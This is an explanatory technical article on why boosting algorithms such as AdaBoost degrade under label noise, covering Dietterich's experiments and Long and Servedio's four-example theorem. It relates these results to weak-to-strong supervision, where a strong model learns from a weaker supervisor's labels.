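# Boosting's sensitivity to label noise and its implications for weak-to-strong supervision

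## Boosting, weak-to-strong training and kinds of label noise

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many barely accurate classifiers into one accurate classifier. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, and a learning algorithm finds the rule from labeled training examples. The founders of boosting theory assumed that those labels were correct, but in practice some are usually wrong. These errors are called label noise, and several of the best-known boosting algorithms perform poorly when the training data contains them.

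Weak-to-strong supervision is a newer idea than boosting and comes from research on making AI systems do what people intend. A capable model learns from the labels of a less capable source, either a smaller model or a person judging work that is beyond them. Some of those labels will be wrong, and perhaps nobody can tell which. Researchers have studied how boosting handles wrong labels for as long as boosting has existed, so their work is a natural place to look for warnings about weak-to-strong supervision, and perhaps for remedies. How much of it applies depends on what "weak" means in each field and on how the labels go wrong.

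### Weak learning and Schapire's answer

Boosting grew out of a model of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner draws random examples from an unknown distribution, each labelled by an unknown target rule. For any distribution and any error level the user chooses, it must, with high probability, output a rule whose error on fresh examples is below that level, and do so in polynomial time. Michael Kearns and Valiant later relaxed the accuracy requirement by defining a weak learner, which only has to do slightly better than a coin flip, but still on every distribution. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) gives the definition in its current form: for any set of weights on the training examples, the weak learner returns a classifier whose weighted error is at most ½ − γ, where γ is the learner's edge. With an edge of 0.01, the classifier labels at least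 51 per cent of the examples correctly, by weight.

Kearns and Valiant asked whether every class of rules that can be learned weakly can also be learned to arbitrary accuracy. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) recounts two reasons for doubt. Kearns had argued that the obvious approach, running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, would not work. (Every run could make the same mistakes.) Kearns and Valiant had also found a class of rules that can be learned weakly but not to arbitrary accuracy when the examples always come from the uniform distribution.

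Schapire proved that the answer is still yes, and the proof relies on the weak learner's guarantee holding for every distribution. The algorithm runs the weak learner three times. The first run uses the original examples and yields a classifier h₁. For the second run, the algorithm filters the examples so that h₁ is right on only about half of them. Since h₁ does no better than chance on these examples, the weak learner must learn something new to meet its guarantee, and this run yields h₂. The third run uses only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. The output is the majority vote of the three classifiers.

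If each classifier errs with probability at most a on its own distribution, the vote errs with probability at most 3a² − 2a³. This reduces an error of 40 per cent only modestly, to 35 per cent, but the construction can be applied again to its own output. Four more levels bring the error to roughly 28, 20, 10 and then 3 per cent, and require up to 243 runs of the weak learner in total.

The filter for the second run identifies h₁'s errors by comparing its predictions with the given labels. Suppose h₁ errs on a tenth of the examples and, independently, a tenth of the labels are wrong. Then h₁ disagrees with the given label 18 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases h₁ is right and the label is wrong. The filtering that makes boosting work therefore raises the share of wrong labels from a tenth to about a quarter in the second run.

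### AdaBoost

The early constructions were awkward to use. In 1995 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost, which removed many of the practical difficulties and became the standard boosting algorithm. Schapire (2002), in *Advances in Boosting*, sets it out as follows. There are m training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and each starts with the same weight, D₁(i) = 1/m. In every round t the algorithm does four things:

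1. It calls the weak learner on the weighted examples and receives a classifier hₜ.
2. It computes the weighted error εₜ, the total weight of the examples on which hₜ(xᵢ) differs from yᵢ.
3. It gives the classifier a vote αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
4. It sets new weights Dₜ₊₁(i) = Dₜ(i) · exp(−αₜ yᵢ hₜ(xᵢ)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ is whatever number makes the weights sum to one.

After T rounds the final classifier is the sign of the weighted vote f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

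If the first classifier gets three of ten equally weighted examples wrong, its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is about 0.42. The product yᵢhₜ(xᵢ) is −1 for a mistake and +1 for a correct answer, so the update raises the weight of each mistake from 0.10 to about 0.167 and lowers that of each correct example to about 0.071. The three mistakes now hold half of the total weight, so the first classifier does no better than a coin flip on the new weights. Schapire's 1990 filter created the same situation. A classifier with no edge (ε = 0.5) gets a vote of zero.

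AdaBoost greedily minimises the average of exp(−margin) over the training set, one classifier at a time. An example's margin, yᵢf(xᵢ), is the combined vote for the label it was given, which is positive when the vote agrees with that label and negative when the vote contradicts it. Multiplying out the updates of step 4 shows that an example's weight is proportional to exp(−margin), and that the average of exp(−margin) equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T. AdaBoost therefore lowers the average by making each Zₜ as small as possible. For a given classifier, Zₜ = (1 − εₜ)e^(−α) + εₜe^α, and setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the formula for the vote in step 3. Theorists call a convex, decreasing penalty on the margin a convex potential. Both the exponential and the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)), are convex potentials.

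The same algebra gives the guarantee. With the optimal vote, Zₜ equals √(1 − 4γₜ²), where γₜ is the edge in round t. Since exp(−margin) is at least 1 wherever the vote is wrong, the share of training mistakes after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T) if the edge never falls below γ. With an edge of 0.1 and a thousand examples, 346 rounds are enough to eliminate training mistakes. Høgsgaard verifies that about twice as many rounds give every training example a margin of at least some fixed positive size.

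A "mistake" here is any disagreement with the given label, whether or not that label is correct. The penalty is 0.14 for an example at margin +2, 7.4 at −2 and 55 at −4. If an example is mislabelled and most of the classifiers get it right, its margin is negative and its weight rises each round until the weak learner fits the wrong label. Thomas Dietterich measured the damage in experiments on deliberately mislabelled data.

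### Weak-to-strong training

Companies now shape AI models largely through human judgement: people rate outputs, and training reinforces what they rate highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the point at which this breaks down. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater can say reliably whether the code is safe to run. Since no one could yet experiment on models far beyond human ability, the team at OpenAI put a small model in the place of the human. Their procedure has three steps:

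1. Create the supervisor. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training on a particular task), then let it label a fresh set of examples. These are the weak labels.
2. Train the student. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels.
3. Find the ceiling. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved.

The ceiling serves only for measurement. In the situation that worries the researchers there would be no correct labels to compute it from. The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered or PGR:

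PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and formula.

The longer preprint of OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) includes a small example from image recognition. The supervisor was the 2012 network AlexNet, which labelled 56.6 per cent of the test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of a newer network, DINO ResNet50, which had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 60.7 per cent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7 per cent when trained on correct labels, so its PGR is 4.1/7.1, or about 58 per cent. A second student, built on a stronger DINO network, reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels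 and 74.9 per cent with correct labels, a PGR of about 42 per cent. The second student was more accurate than the first but recovered less of its gap, because PGR measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, not how accurate the model is.

Burns and colleagues hope that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so that the supervisor only has to indicate which task is meant. The student could then do better than the labels it learns from. However, the training objective rewards agreement with the supervisor, including its errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student naively trained on the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In OpenAI's experiments with models of the GPT-4 family, which were far from that limit, students nearly always outperformed their supervisors.

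### Kinds of label noise

Two labellers with the same error rate can affect a learner very differently. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the standard models of label noise, which differ mainly in how tightly they restrict the source of the errors.

Under random classification noise, every label flips independently with the same probability η, the noise rate, which is below one half. An example is an annotator who accidentally mislabels one item in ten, regardless of the item. This is the mildest case because the noise preserves the ranking of candidate rules by error rate. A rule with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. At 20 per cent noise, a rule that errs 5 per cent of the time disagrees with 23 per cent of the labels, and one that errs 15 per cent of the time disagrees with 29 per cent. The gap shrinks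 from ten percentage points to six, but the better rule still disagrees less. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore needs only more data. In the basic bound, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is a factor of 2.8 at 20 per cent noise and 25 at 40 per cent.

Under Massart noise, label flips are still independent, but their probability may vary from example to example, up to a bound η below one half. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, give the example of handwriting, where a reader is more likely to mistake a cursive "e" for an "a" than to misread a capital letter. This kind of noise can make a less accurate rule look better than a more accurate one. Suppose one rule errs on a tenth of all examples, all of them cursive letters whose labels are wrong 40 per cent of the time, and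 another errs on a twentieth, all of them capitals with perfect labels. The first rule's disagreement with the noisy labels is two percentage points higher than the target rule's, and the second's is five points higher, so the worse rule looks better. The target rule still has the lowest expected disagreement, because every label is more likely to be right than wrong.

Under malicious classification noise, each example has probability η of going to an adversary, who may choose its label based on everything that has happened so far. An annotator with a grudge would fit this model if they received a random tenth of the queue and mislabelled only the items where it would do the most harm. Diochnos shows that, when the target is among the candidate rules and computing time is ignored, a learner with enough data can tolerate this noise at rates close to one half.

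Under full malicious noise, the adversary may replace the example as well as its label. Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing an error below 5 per cent therefore requires a noise rate under about 4.8 per cent. In the proof, a share ε of the examples falls at a single point on which two candidate rules differ. The adversary presents that point with the wrong label as often as it appears with the correct one, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. This harsher limit does not apply directly to a weak supervisor, which only labels the questions it is given.

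The agnostic setting makes no assumptions about where the labels come from. There may be no true rule to find, so the learner succeeds if it predicts the given labels about as well as the best classifier in some chosen class. This setting covers systematic errors, which are mistakes that follow a learnable pattern and recur on similar examples. For example, a labeller might approve every long answer and reject every short one.

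If a weak supervisor is a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, the probability that it flips the label on any particular question is either 0 or 1. This violates the Massart bound on every question the supervisor gets wrong, and asking again does not help. Strictly speaking, only the agnostic setting covers such a supervisor. Diochnos makes the related point that labels generated by a previously trained classifier may be wrong more than half the time in some regions.

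Yet the errors may still be effectively random for the student. The *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* preprint describes a simple test of this on science questions. In one condition, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce all its errors. In the other, the experimenters randomly flipped correct labels until the error rate matched. The student barely improved on the first supervisor but clearly outperformed the randomly flipped labels. Whether an error counts as noise therefore depends on what the student can predict, not on the labeller alone.

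### How the two subjects correspond

The phrase "weak-to-strong" has different meanings in the two literatures. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) is about boosting, which converts a weak learner into a strong one. In that setting the labels are correct, and the final classifier gets its accuracy from them because the booster uses them repeatedly until it has extracted a good rule. In weak-to-strong training, a strong learner is trained on labels from a weaker supervisor. Any accuracy the student has beyond its supervisor's comes from pretraining, and the labels can only help elicit it.

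Some papers connect boosting with weak-to-strong training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the idea of turning weak into strong back to boosting, although they consider training one model on another's outputs a closer relative. *EnsemW2S* (2025) runs AdaBoost on weak language models to make a better supervisor. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) likens a training loop for language models to boosting, with a low-quality labeller as the weak learner and extra weight on difficult prompts. It measures the labeller's quality by its advantage over one that is always wrong, a much lower baseline than a coin flip. All three papers borrow boosting's procedure or vocabulary. Treating the theorems about noisy labels as predictions about student models goes further and is an inference.

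Boosting's central theorem relies on an assumption that a weak supervisor cannot satisfy. Høgsgaard proves that AdaBoost's error on fresh data shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, if the weak learner keeps its edge over random guessing on every weighting of every sample. Random label noise rules that assumption out. Every classifier disagrees with fresh noisy labels at least a share η of the time, where η is the noise rate, so the error cannot shrink to zero and the weak learner must lose its edge at some point. The only part of boosting theory that still applies to a weak supervisor is the part that covers what happens after that.

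Weak-to-strong training also resembles boosting in its loss function, since ordinary fine-tuning on two-way labels minimises the logistic loss, which belongs to the same family as AdaBoost's exponential loss. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(margin)). If a student leans towards the correct answer by 3 units, this magnitude is 0.95 when the weak label contradicts the student and 0.05 when it agrees. The labels that a good student has most reason to doubt therefore influence it most, in this case about twenty times as strongly as the labels it agrees with. For AdaBoost the corresponding ratio is about 400, and it grows without limit as the disagreement widens. A student should therefore be sensitive to label noise in the same way, but less severely, at least if it trains long enough.

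The theorems need more care because many of them measure success against the noisy labels, whereas PGR measures it against the true labels. In the agnostic setting, if the student can represent the supervisor's rule, the classifier that best fits the weak labels is a copy of the supervisor. A learner that meets the agnostic standard perfectly then has a PGR of zero.

A booster that handles a harder noise model does not necessarily handle an easier one. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a booster for the agnostic setting does not yield a booster for Massart noise, although agnostic noise is more general. The agnostic booster needs a weak learner that beats random guessing under agnostic noise, and for some simple classes of rules no efficient one is believed to exist. Every such theorem makes a similar assumption about how its weak learner performs on the weightings the booster chooses.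 A pretrained student that goes through its weak labels once or twice, with no reweighting between passes, may satisfy none of these assumptions and still learn the task.

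## Dietterich's test of AdaBoost on mislabelled data

By the late 1990s, researchers had seen signs that AdaBoost coped badly with wrong labels. Ross Quinlan reported poor results on noisy data in a 1996 talk. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, cautioned that boosting seemed especially susceptible to noise. Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured the problem by corrupting a known share of the labels and comparing AdaBoost with two other ways of combining trees.

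### The experiment

A decision tree puts an example through a series of tests, such as "is the patient over 60?", and assigns the label at the end of the branch. Dietterich grew single trees with C4.5 and compared them with three kinds of ensemble, in which many trees vote. In bagging, each of 200 trees learns from its own resample, a set of m examples drawn with replacement from the m training examples. In randomisation, each of 200 trees learns from the full training set, but the program picks every test at random from the 20 best candidates. The third ensemble was AdaBoost with up to 100 trees.

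Without added noise, AdaBoost was the best of the four methods. It was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 of 33 public datasets and never significantly less accurate. Against bagging it had 8 wins, 1 loss and 24 ties.

Dietterich ran the noise test on nine datasets on which at least two of the methods had differed significantly. He picked 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the examples at random and gave each a wrong label. The table shows wins, losses and ties for the method named first in each column.

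| Labels corrupted | AdaBoost v. single tree | AdaBoost v. bagging | AdaBoost v. randomisation | Bagging v. single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 | 7–0–2 |

AdaBoost's lead over bagging disappeared at 5 per cent noise, a rate that many real datasets probably exceed. At 20 per cent it never beat bagging, and on six of the nine datasets it was less accurate than a single tree. Bagging never lost to a single tree at any noise level.

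Some of the individual wins may be false positives, because Dietterich used a significance test that he knew found differences too often. That flaw is less likely to explain a swing from 5–0 to 0–6. He also corrupted the labels before splitting the data, so the test sets contained wrong labels too. Random noise in the test labels narrows the measured gap between two classifiers, so this should have made the differences look smaller.

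### Where the weight went

Dietterich suspected that the mislabelled examples were attracting too much weight, and he checked this on "sick", a dataset of thyroid patients. Of its 2,800 training examples, 560 had corrupted labels. Within a few rounds, these 560 held about half of the total weight, and their share stayed there. On average, a mislabelled example then carried about four times as much weight as a correctly labelled one. The individual trees became nearly useless, with error rates around 45 per cent and little more agreement than chance would produce.

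The figure of one half follows from AdaBoost's update rule. Suppose that all examples have equal weight, 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, and the weak learner does as well as anyone could ask and returns the true rule. The true rule disagrees with exactly the wrong labels, so its weighted error is 0.2 and its vote is

α = ½ ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 2.

The update multiplies the weight of each wrong label by e^α = 2 and that of each right label by e^(−α) = ½. The total weight of the wrong labels rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and that of the right labels falls from 0.8 to 0.4. After normalising, each group holds half the weight, so the true rule has a weighted error of 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

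Because the noise is random, wrong and right labels carry equal total weight within any large group of similar examples, as well as in the whole dataset. About a fifth of the examples in each group have wrong labels at double weight, and the rest have right labels at half weight. Under the new weights, a label is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, whatever the example looks like, so the weighted data no longer contain any information about the true rule. If the next tree still beats a coin flip on these data, it has memorised some of the wrong labels.

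The same thing happens at any noise rate η below one half, since η·e^α and (1 − η)·e^(−α) both equal √(η(1 − η)). With fewer wrong labels, each one gets more weight. A wrong label ends up with 4 times the weight of a right one at 20 per cent noise, 9 times at 10 per cent and 19 times at 5 per cent. This may be part of why AdaBoost lost its lead so early in Dietterich's test.

Kivinen and Warmuth show in *Boosting as Entropy Projection* that AdaBoost chooses, among all weightings on which the last classifier does no better than chance, the one closest to the old weights, as measured by relative entropy. They suggest that staying close to the old weights helps the booster avoid overreacting to noise. But this cannot help if the last classifier was the true rule, because every weighting that meets the condition then puts half of the weight on mislabelled examples.

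The derivation covers one round and a perfect classifier, whereas C4.5 found only approximations to the true rule over many rounds. The wrong labels' share of the weight still settled at one half, probably because deviations correct themselves. If the share is below half, the true rule has an edge again, the weak learner can find something close to it, and the next update raises the share. If the share is above half, the weak learner does better by fitting the wrong labels, and their share falls.

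### Why bagging held up

Bagging draws each resample without regard to which examples the earlier trees got wrong, so at 20 per cent noise about 20 per cent of the labels in every resample are wrong, however many trees the ensemble has. AdaBoost's later trees learn from data in which mislabelled examples have about half of the weight.

The resampling also helps. A resample of size m omits a particular example with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, which is about 36.8 per cent for large m. In an ensemble of 200 trees, roughly 74 are therefore trained without a given wrong label. Dietterich reasons that a single wrong label can change a tree substantially, because C4.5 adds extra splits to isolate it and so fragments the data around it. Since each tree misses a different set of wrong labels, the trees err on different examples and the vote cancels many of their mistakes. Consistent with this, he found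 that bagged trees became more diverse when he added noise.

Randomised trees are a useful comparison because each is trained on every wrong label. Adding noise hardly changed their diversity, and bagging beat them 5–1 (with 3 ties) at 5 per cent noise and 6–1 (with 2 ties) at 10 per cent. Dietterich still regarded his explanation of bagging as a hypothesis that needed testing.

Choosing bagging over a more elaborate method may also sacrifice little accuracy when labels are clean. Banfield, Hall and colleagues compared bagging with seven alternatives on 57 public datasets in *A Comparison of Decision Tree Ensemble Creation Techniques*, and the best method was significantly more accurate than bagging on only eight of them.

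### Other experiments

Noise can also harm boosted neural networks. In *Popular Ensemble Methods*, Opitz and Maclin (2011) added 5 to 30 per cent noise to both the inputs and the labels of four datasets, then trained ensembles of neural networks on them. As the noise increased, bagging generally gained more over a single network, while AdaBoost gained much less and sometimes did worse than the single network. They also built artificial data in which a straight boundary separated two classes and all the wrong labels lay on one side of it. With a fifth of the data mislabelled, adding more networks could raise the error of the boosted ensembles but did not raise bagging's. These one-sided mistakes are closer to a supervisor's systematic errors than Dietterich's random ones are.

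The main evidence on the other side comes from Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*. They argue that AdaBoost can fit every wrong label and still predict well if the trees are large and there are many rounds. A large tree can isolate a mislabelled example in a tiny region, and averaging over further rounds shrinks that region. In one simulation with 20 features, the correct label was always the same, but 1,000 of the 5,000 training examples had the other label. AdaBoost's error on new examples peaked at 14 per cent after nine rounds, then fell to 1.8 per cent after 100 and 0.08 per cent after 1,000. This is compatible with the half-the-weight derivation. If the late trees learn mostly from random labels, their mistakes away from the mislabelled points are close to random, and a vote over many trees averages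 them out.

It is less clear how far the result extends to real data. In a similar simulation with only two features, where a fenced-off region takes up much more of the space, AdaBoost still gave the wrong answer on 13 per cent of the area. Wyner and colleagues also flipped 5 per cent of the training labels in five real datasets. AdaBoost's error rose by only 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, but they did not test 20 per cent noise or compare AdaBoost with a single tree. Dietterich's trees were not small either, and his boosted ensembles still lost. His results cover ensembles of up to 100 trees, and a much longer run might have done better.

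Most boosting today is gradient boosting, in which each new tree fits the gradient of a loss function. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, tested XGBoost, a widely used version, and found a milder form of the same problem. By the tenth round, gradients on mislabelled examples were on average 1.5 times as large as those on correctly labelled ones. With 10 per cent of labels wrong at random, the model at first predicted the true label for most of the mislabelled training examples. It took about 95 rounds to become as likely to repeat the wrong label as to predict the true one. This took about 60 rounds when the errors were systematic, with each class mistaken for one particular other class. Each experiment was run only once, but the results suggest that early stopping protects against label noise, though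 less so when the errors are systematic.

The boosting implementation also affects robustness to label noise. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that XGBoost was slightly more robust than a random forest, which is a bagged ensemble of randomised trees, and that plain gradient boosting was much more robust than XGBoost.

A gentler loss function may not be enough by itself to protect boosting from label noise. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, found no significant difference under random noise between AdaBoost and LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. Both did worse than two boosting algorithms that stop raising the weight of examples they repeatedly misclassify.

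### What this predicts for a student model

None of these experiments involved a pretrained student, so what follows is an inference. A weak-to-strong training method might give extra weight to the questions on which the student disagrees with its supervisor. The aim would be reasonable enough, since the student seems to have the most to learn on those questions.

When the student and supervisor disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so if the student is more accurate overall, the supervisor must be wrong in more than half of their disagreements. If the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time and the student 90 per cent, with independent errors, they disagree on 26 per cent of questions, and the supervisor is wrong on 69 per cent of those. If the method put half of the training weight on disagreements, as AdaBoost does, the share of weight on wrong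 labels would rise from 20 per cent to about 36 per cent. With a student that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would rise to about 42 per cent.

When the student shares a mistake with its supervisor, the two agree, so a method that gives extra weight to disagreements would neither emphasize that mistake nor correct it. The extra weight would fall on the supervisor's other mistakes, which the student was already getting right. Such a method should therefore concentrate training on the supervisor's errors, and the best students could lose the most accuracy.

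## Long and Servedio's four-example failure of boosting

In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2008) proved that a gentler penalty than the exponential loss is not enough to make boosting safe, as long as the penalty is convex and the final classifier is a weighted vote over a fixed set of base classifiers. Dietterich's results had left open the possibility that the exponential loss was the whole problem and that a gentler penalty would fix it. Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe built MadaBoost partly on that reasoning. Its penalty rises only linearly once the margin is negative, which caps the weight any one example can have.

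### The theorem

The theorem covers every convex potential φ that has a continuous derivative, slopes downwards at zero and tends to zero for large margins. MadaBoost's penalty qualifies, as do the exponential and logistic losses. Choose any such φ and any noise rate η above zero and below one half. Then there is a set of four examples such that:

1. some weighted vote over two base classifiers labels all four correctly, so boosting learns the set easily when the labels are clean;
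2. if each label flips with probability η, the vote that minimises φ gets two of the four wrong.

Success here is measured against the true labels, so the booster ends up no better than random guessing at the task. The booster is trained on the exact noisy distribution, so sampling error does not cause the failure and more data would not help.

The dataset in the theorem is chosen last, to suit the penalty and the noise rate. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, even against the mildest kind of noise, but it does not imply that 10 per cent noise ruins boosting on whatever dataset a practitioner has.

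### The four examples

Each example is a point in the plane, and the two base classifiers simply return its coordinates, h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = x₂. The booster chooses weights α₁ and α₂ and predicts the sign of α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. All four examples are positive:

- one "large-margin" example at (1, 0);
- two copies of a "penaliser" at (γ, −γ);
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ).

Here γ is a small positive number. With weights (1, 0), the combined classifier labels all four examples correctly, with a vote of 1 on the large-margin example and γ on the other three. Like a weak learner's edge, γ measures how much the base classifiers help on the hard examples.

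The exponential loss with 10 per cent noise and γ = 0.05 illustrates the failure. Ten per cent noise amounts to nine correctly labelled copies of each example and one flipped copy. The total loss on an example with vote v is then 9e^(−v) + e^v, which reaches its minimum of 6 when v is about 1.10. Raising the vote further reduces the loss on the nine correct copies by less than it increases the loss on the flipped one.

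If all four examples could have a vote of 1.10, the total loss would be 24. But giving the penalisers and the puller a vote of 1.10 along the direction (1, 0) requires α₁ = 22. The large-margin example then also has a vote of 22, and its single flipped copy adds e²², or about 3.6 billion, to the loss.

| Weights (α₁, α₂) | Vote on large-margin example | Vote on each penaliser | Vote on puller | Total cost | Mistakes |
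|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (22, 0) | 22 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.6 billion | 0 |
| (1.28, 0) | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 34.62 | 0 |
| (1.27, 2.01) | 1.27 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 33.57 | 2 |

The flipped copy therefore limits α₁ to about 1.28, which gives the other three examples almost no vote. The booster can still lower the loss by raising α₂, which doesn't affect the large-margin example because its second coordinate is zero. Raising α₂ increases the puller's margin five times as fast as it reduces each penaliser's. Between the second and third rows of the table, the puller's loss falls by 2.64 while the two penalisers' combined loss rises by 1.59. Because the fall is larger than the rise, the booster raises α₂ and misclassifies both penalisers.

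The bottom row is the minimum over all weights. Weights that label all four examples correctly cannot bring the loss below 33.69, which is slightly above that minimum, so minimizing the loss produces a classifier that makes mistakes. With clean labels, the booster could keep raising α₁, and the loss would fall towards zero with every example correct.

The flipped copies of the penalisers cause little of this damage. A wrong label on an easy example, which the correct rule classifies confidently, causes mistakes on hard examples whose own labels are mostly right. Dietterich's explanation was that boosting wastes effort fitting wrong labels, but here the booster never fits the wrong label on the large-margin example and only becomes less confident in the correct one.

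At 10 per cent noise, the minimum of the exponential loss misclassifies the penalisers when γ is below about 0.074. This threshold falls to about 0.050 at 1 per cent noise and about 0.034 at 0.1 per cent, so reducing the noise a hundredfold only roughly halves it. For the logistic loss at 10 per cent noise, the threshold is about 0.057, so a gentler loss shrinks the range of datasets on which boosting fails but does not eliminate it.

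### Early stopping and bounded weights

Two standard precautions against overfitting are to stop after a few rounds and to limit the size of the weights. The journal version of the theorem, in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009), applies to boosting with either precaution.

Early stopping does not prevent this failure, even though the bad solution is the end point of the minimisation. A booster changes one weight per round, choosing the base classifier along which the cost falls fastest and moving to the lowest point in that direction. Long and Servedio rotate the four examples around the origin until the bad minimum lies on one of the axes. They also choose γ (about 0.07 in the example above) so that this axis is the steeper of the two at the start. The booster therefore goes straight to the bad minimum in its first round and stays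 there, so it has 50 per cent error whenever it stops.

This argument depends on the booster moving along one axis at a time. Ordinary gradient descent changes all the weights at once, and rotating the data does not affect it. When γ is 0.05, its first step from zero on the four examples points in the direction of about (9.2, 1.2), which classifies them all correctly. Stopping early would therefore let gradient descent classify these data correctly, but it cannot do the same for the booster.

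The other precaution is an L1 bound, which requires |α₁| + |α₂| to stay below a fixed number C. A tight bound works on the four original examples. With the exponential loss and 10 per cent noise, any C up to 1.10 puts all the weight on α₁ and gives the correct classifier. Long and Servedio use different data for this part of the theorem, with one positive example at (2γ, −γ) and another, slightly less common, at (−γ, 2γ). Equal weights label both correctly. But they choose γ after C is fixed, and make it so small that every permitted vote is close to zero. The loss is almost linear over that range, so the booster gains about as much from enlarging a correct vote as from correcting a wrong one. It puts all its weight on α₁, which favours the more common example, and misclassifies the other. The resulting error can be arbitrarily close to 50 per cent.

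In that construction, the same calculation gives the same bad classifier even when every label is correct, so noise is hardly the cause. The construction shows that a bound chosen without looking at the data can be too tight for the task. Long and Servedio leave open whether a bound that adapts to the data could protect against noise, though they suspect it could not.

### The 21-feature experiment

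Base classifiers in most boosting algorithms return a label, not a coordinate, so Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with 21 features that are each +1 or −1. They generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples, with the true label y equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each dataset has the same three groups as the theorem:

- In 1,000 large-margin examples, all 21 features equal y.
- In 1,000 pullers, the first 11 features equal y and the last 10 equal −y.
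- In 2,000 penalisers, a random 5 of the first 11 features and a random 6 of the last 10 equal y, and the rest equal −y.

A majority vote over all 21 features is always right, though only by 11 votes to 10 on the pullers and penalisers. A vote over just the first 11 features is unanimous and correct on the large-margin examples and the pullers, but wrong by 6 votes to 5 on every penaliser. Wrong labels on the large-margin examples push a booster towards the 11-feature vote.

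Long and Servedio flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran three boosters for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 per cent for LogitBoost and 27 per cent for MadaBoost. Error was higher for boosters whose losses penalize confident mistakes more steeply, but even MadaBoost did badly.

Long and Servedio do not specify whether "training error" is measured against the noisy labels or the true ones. If it is measured against the noisy labels, a perfect classifier would have 10 per cent error, and the boosters' error on the true labels would be roughly 29, 25 and 21 per cent. This assumes that the boosters did not fit individual flipped labels, which is hard to do with 21 features and 4,000 examples. The error on the true labels is large under either interpretation, though well below the theorem's 50 per cent.

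Cheamanunkul and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,600 training examples and 200 rounds, and measured error against both the noisy and the true test labels. At 10 per cent noise, AdaBoost had an error rate of 25 per cent on the noisy labels and 23 per cent on the true ones. Their version of LogitBoost had error rates of 24 and 22 per cent. If the labels were flipped independently, the error rates on the noisy labels should be nearer 28 per cent, so these figures are best treated as approximate. They still confirm that the boosters made many errors on the true labels, not just on the flipped ones.

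They also tried a version with a wider margin, in which 13 of the 21 features agree with the label on the hard examples. At 10 per cent noise, AdaBoost's error on the true labels fell to 2 per cent and LogitBoost's to zero, probably because 6 of the first 11 features now agree with the label on each penaliser, so relying on those 11 features mostly gives the right answer. At 30 per cent noise, the errors were 12 and 11 per cent, about half those with the narrow margin. This fits the thresholds for γ in the four-example case, where the harm also depends on narrow margins.

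### Is the linear model to blame?

Many later papers cite the theorem as proof that convex losses cannot handle label noise. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) object that the failure involves a loss, an algorithm and a class of models. They argue that Long and Servedio's readers blamed the loss and the algorithm when the cause was the model class, the linear vote. Their published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), makes the same argument.

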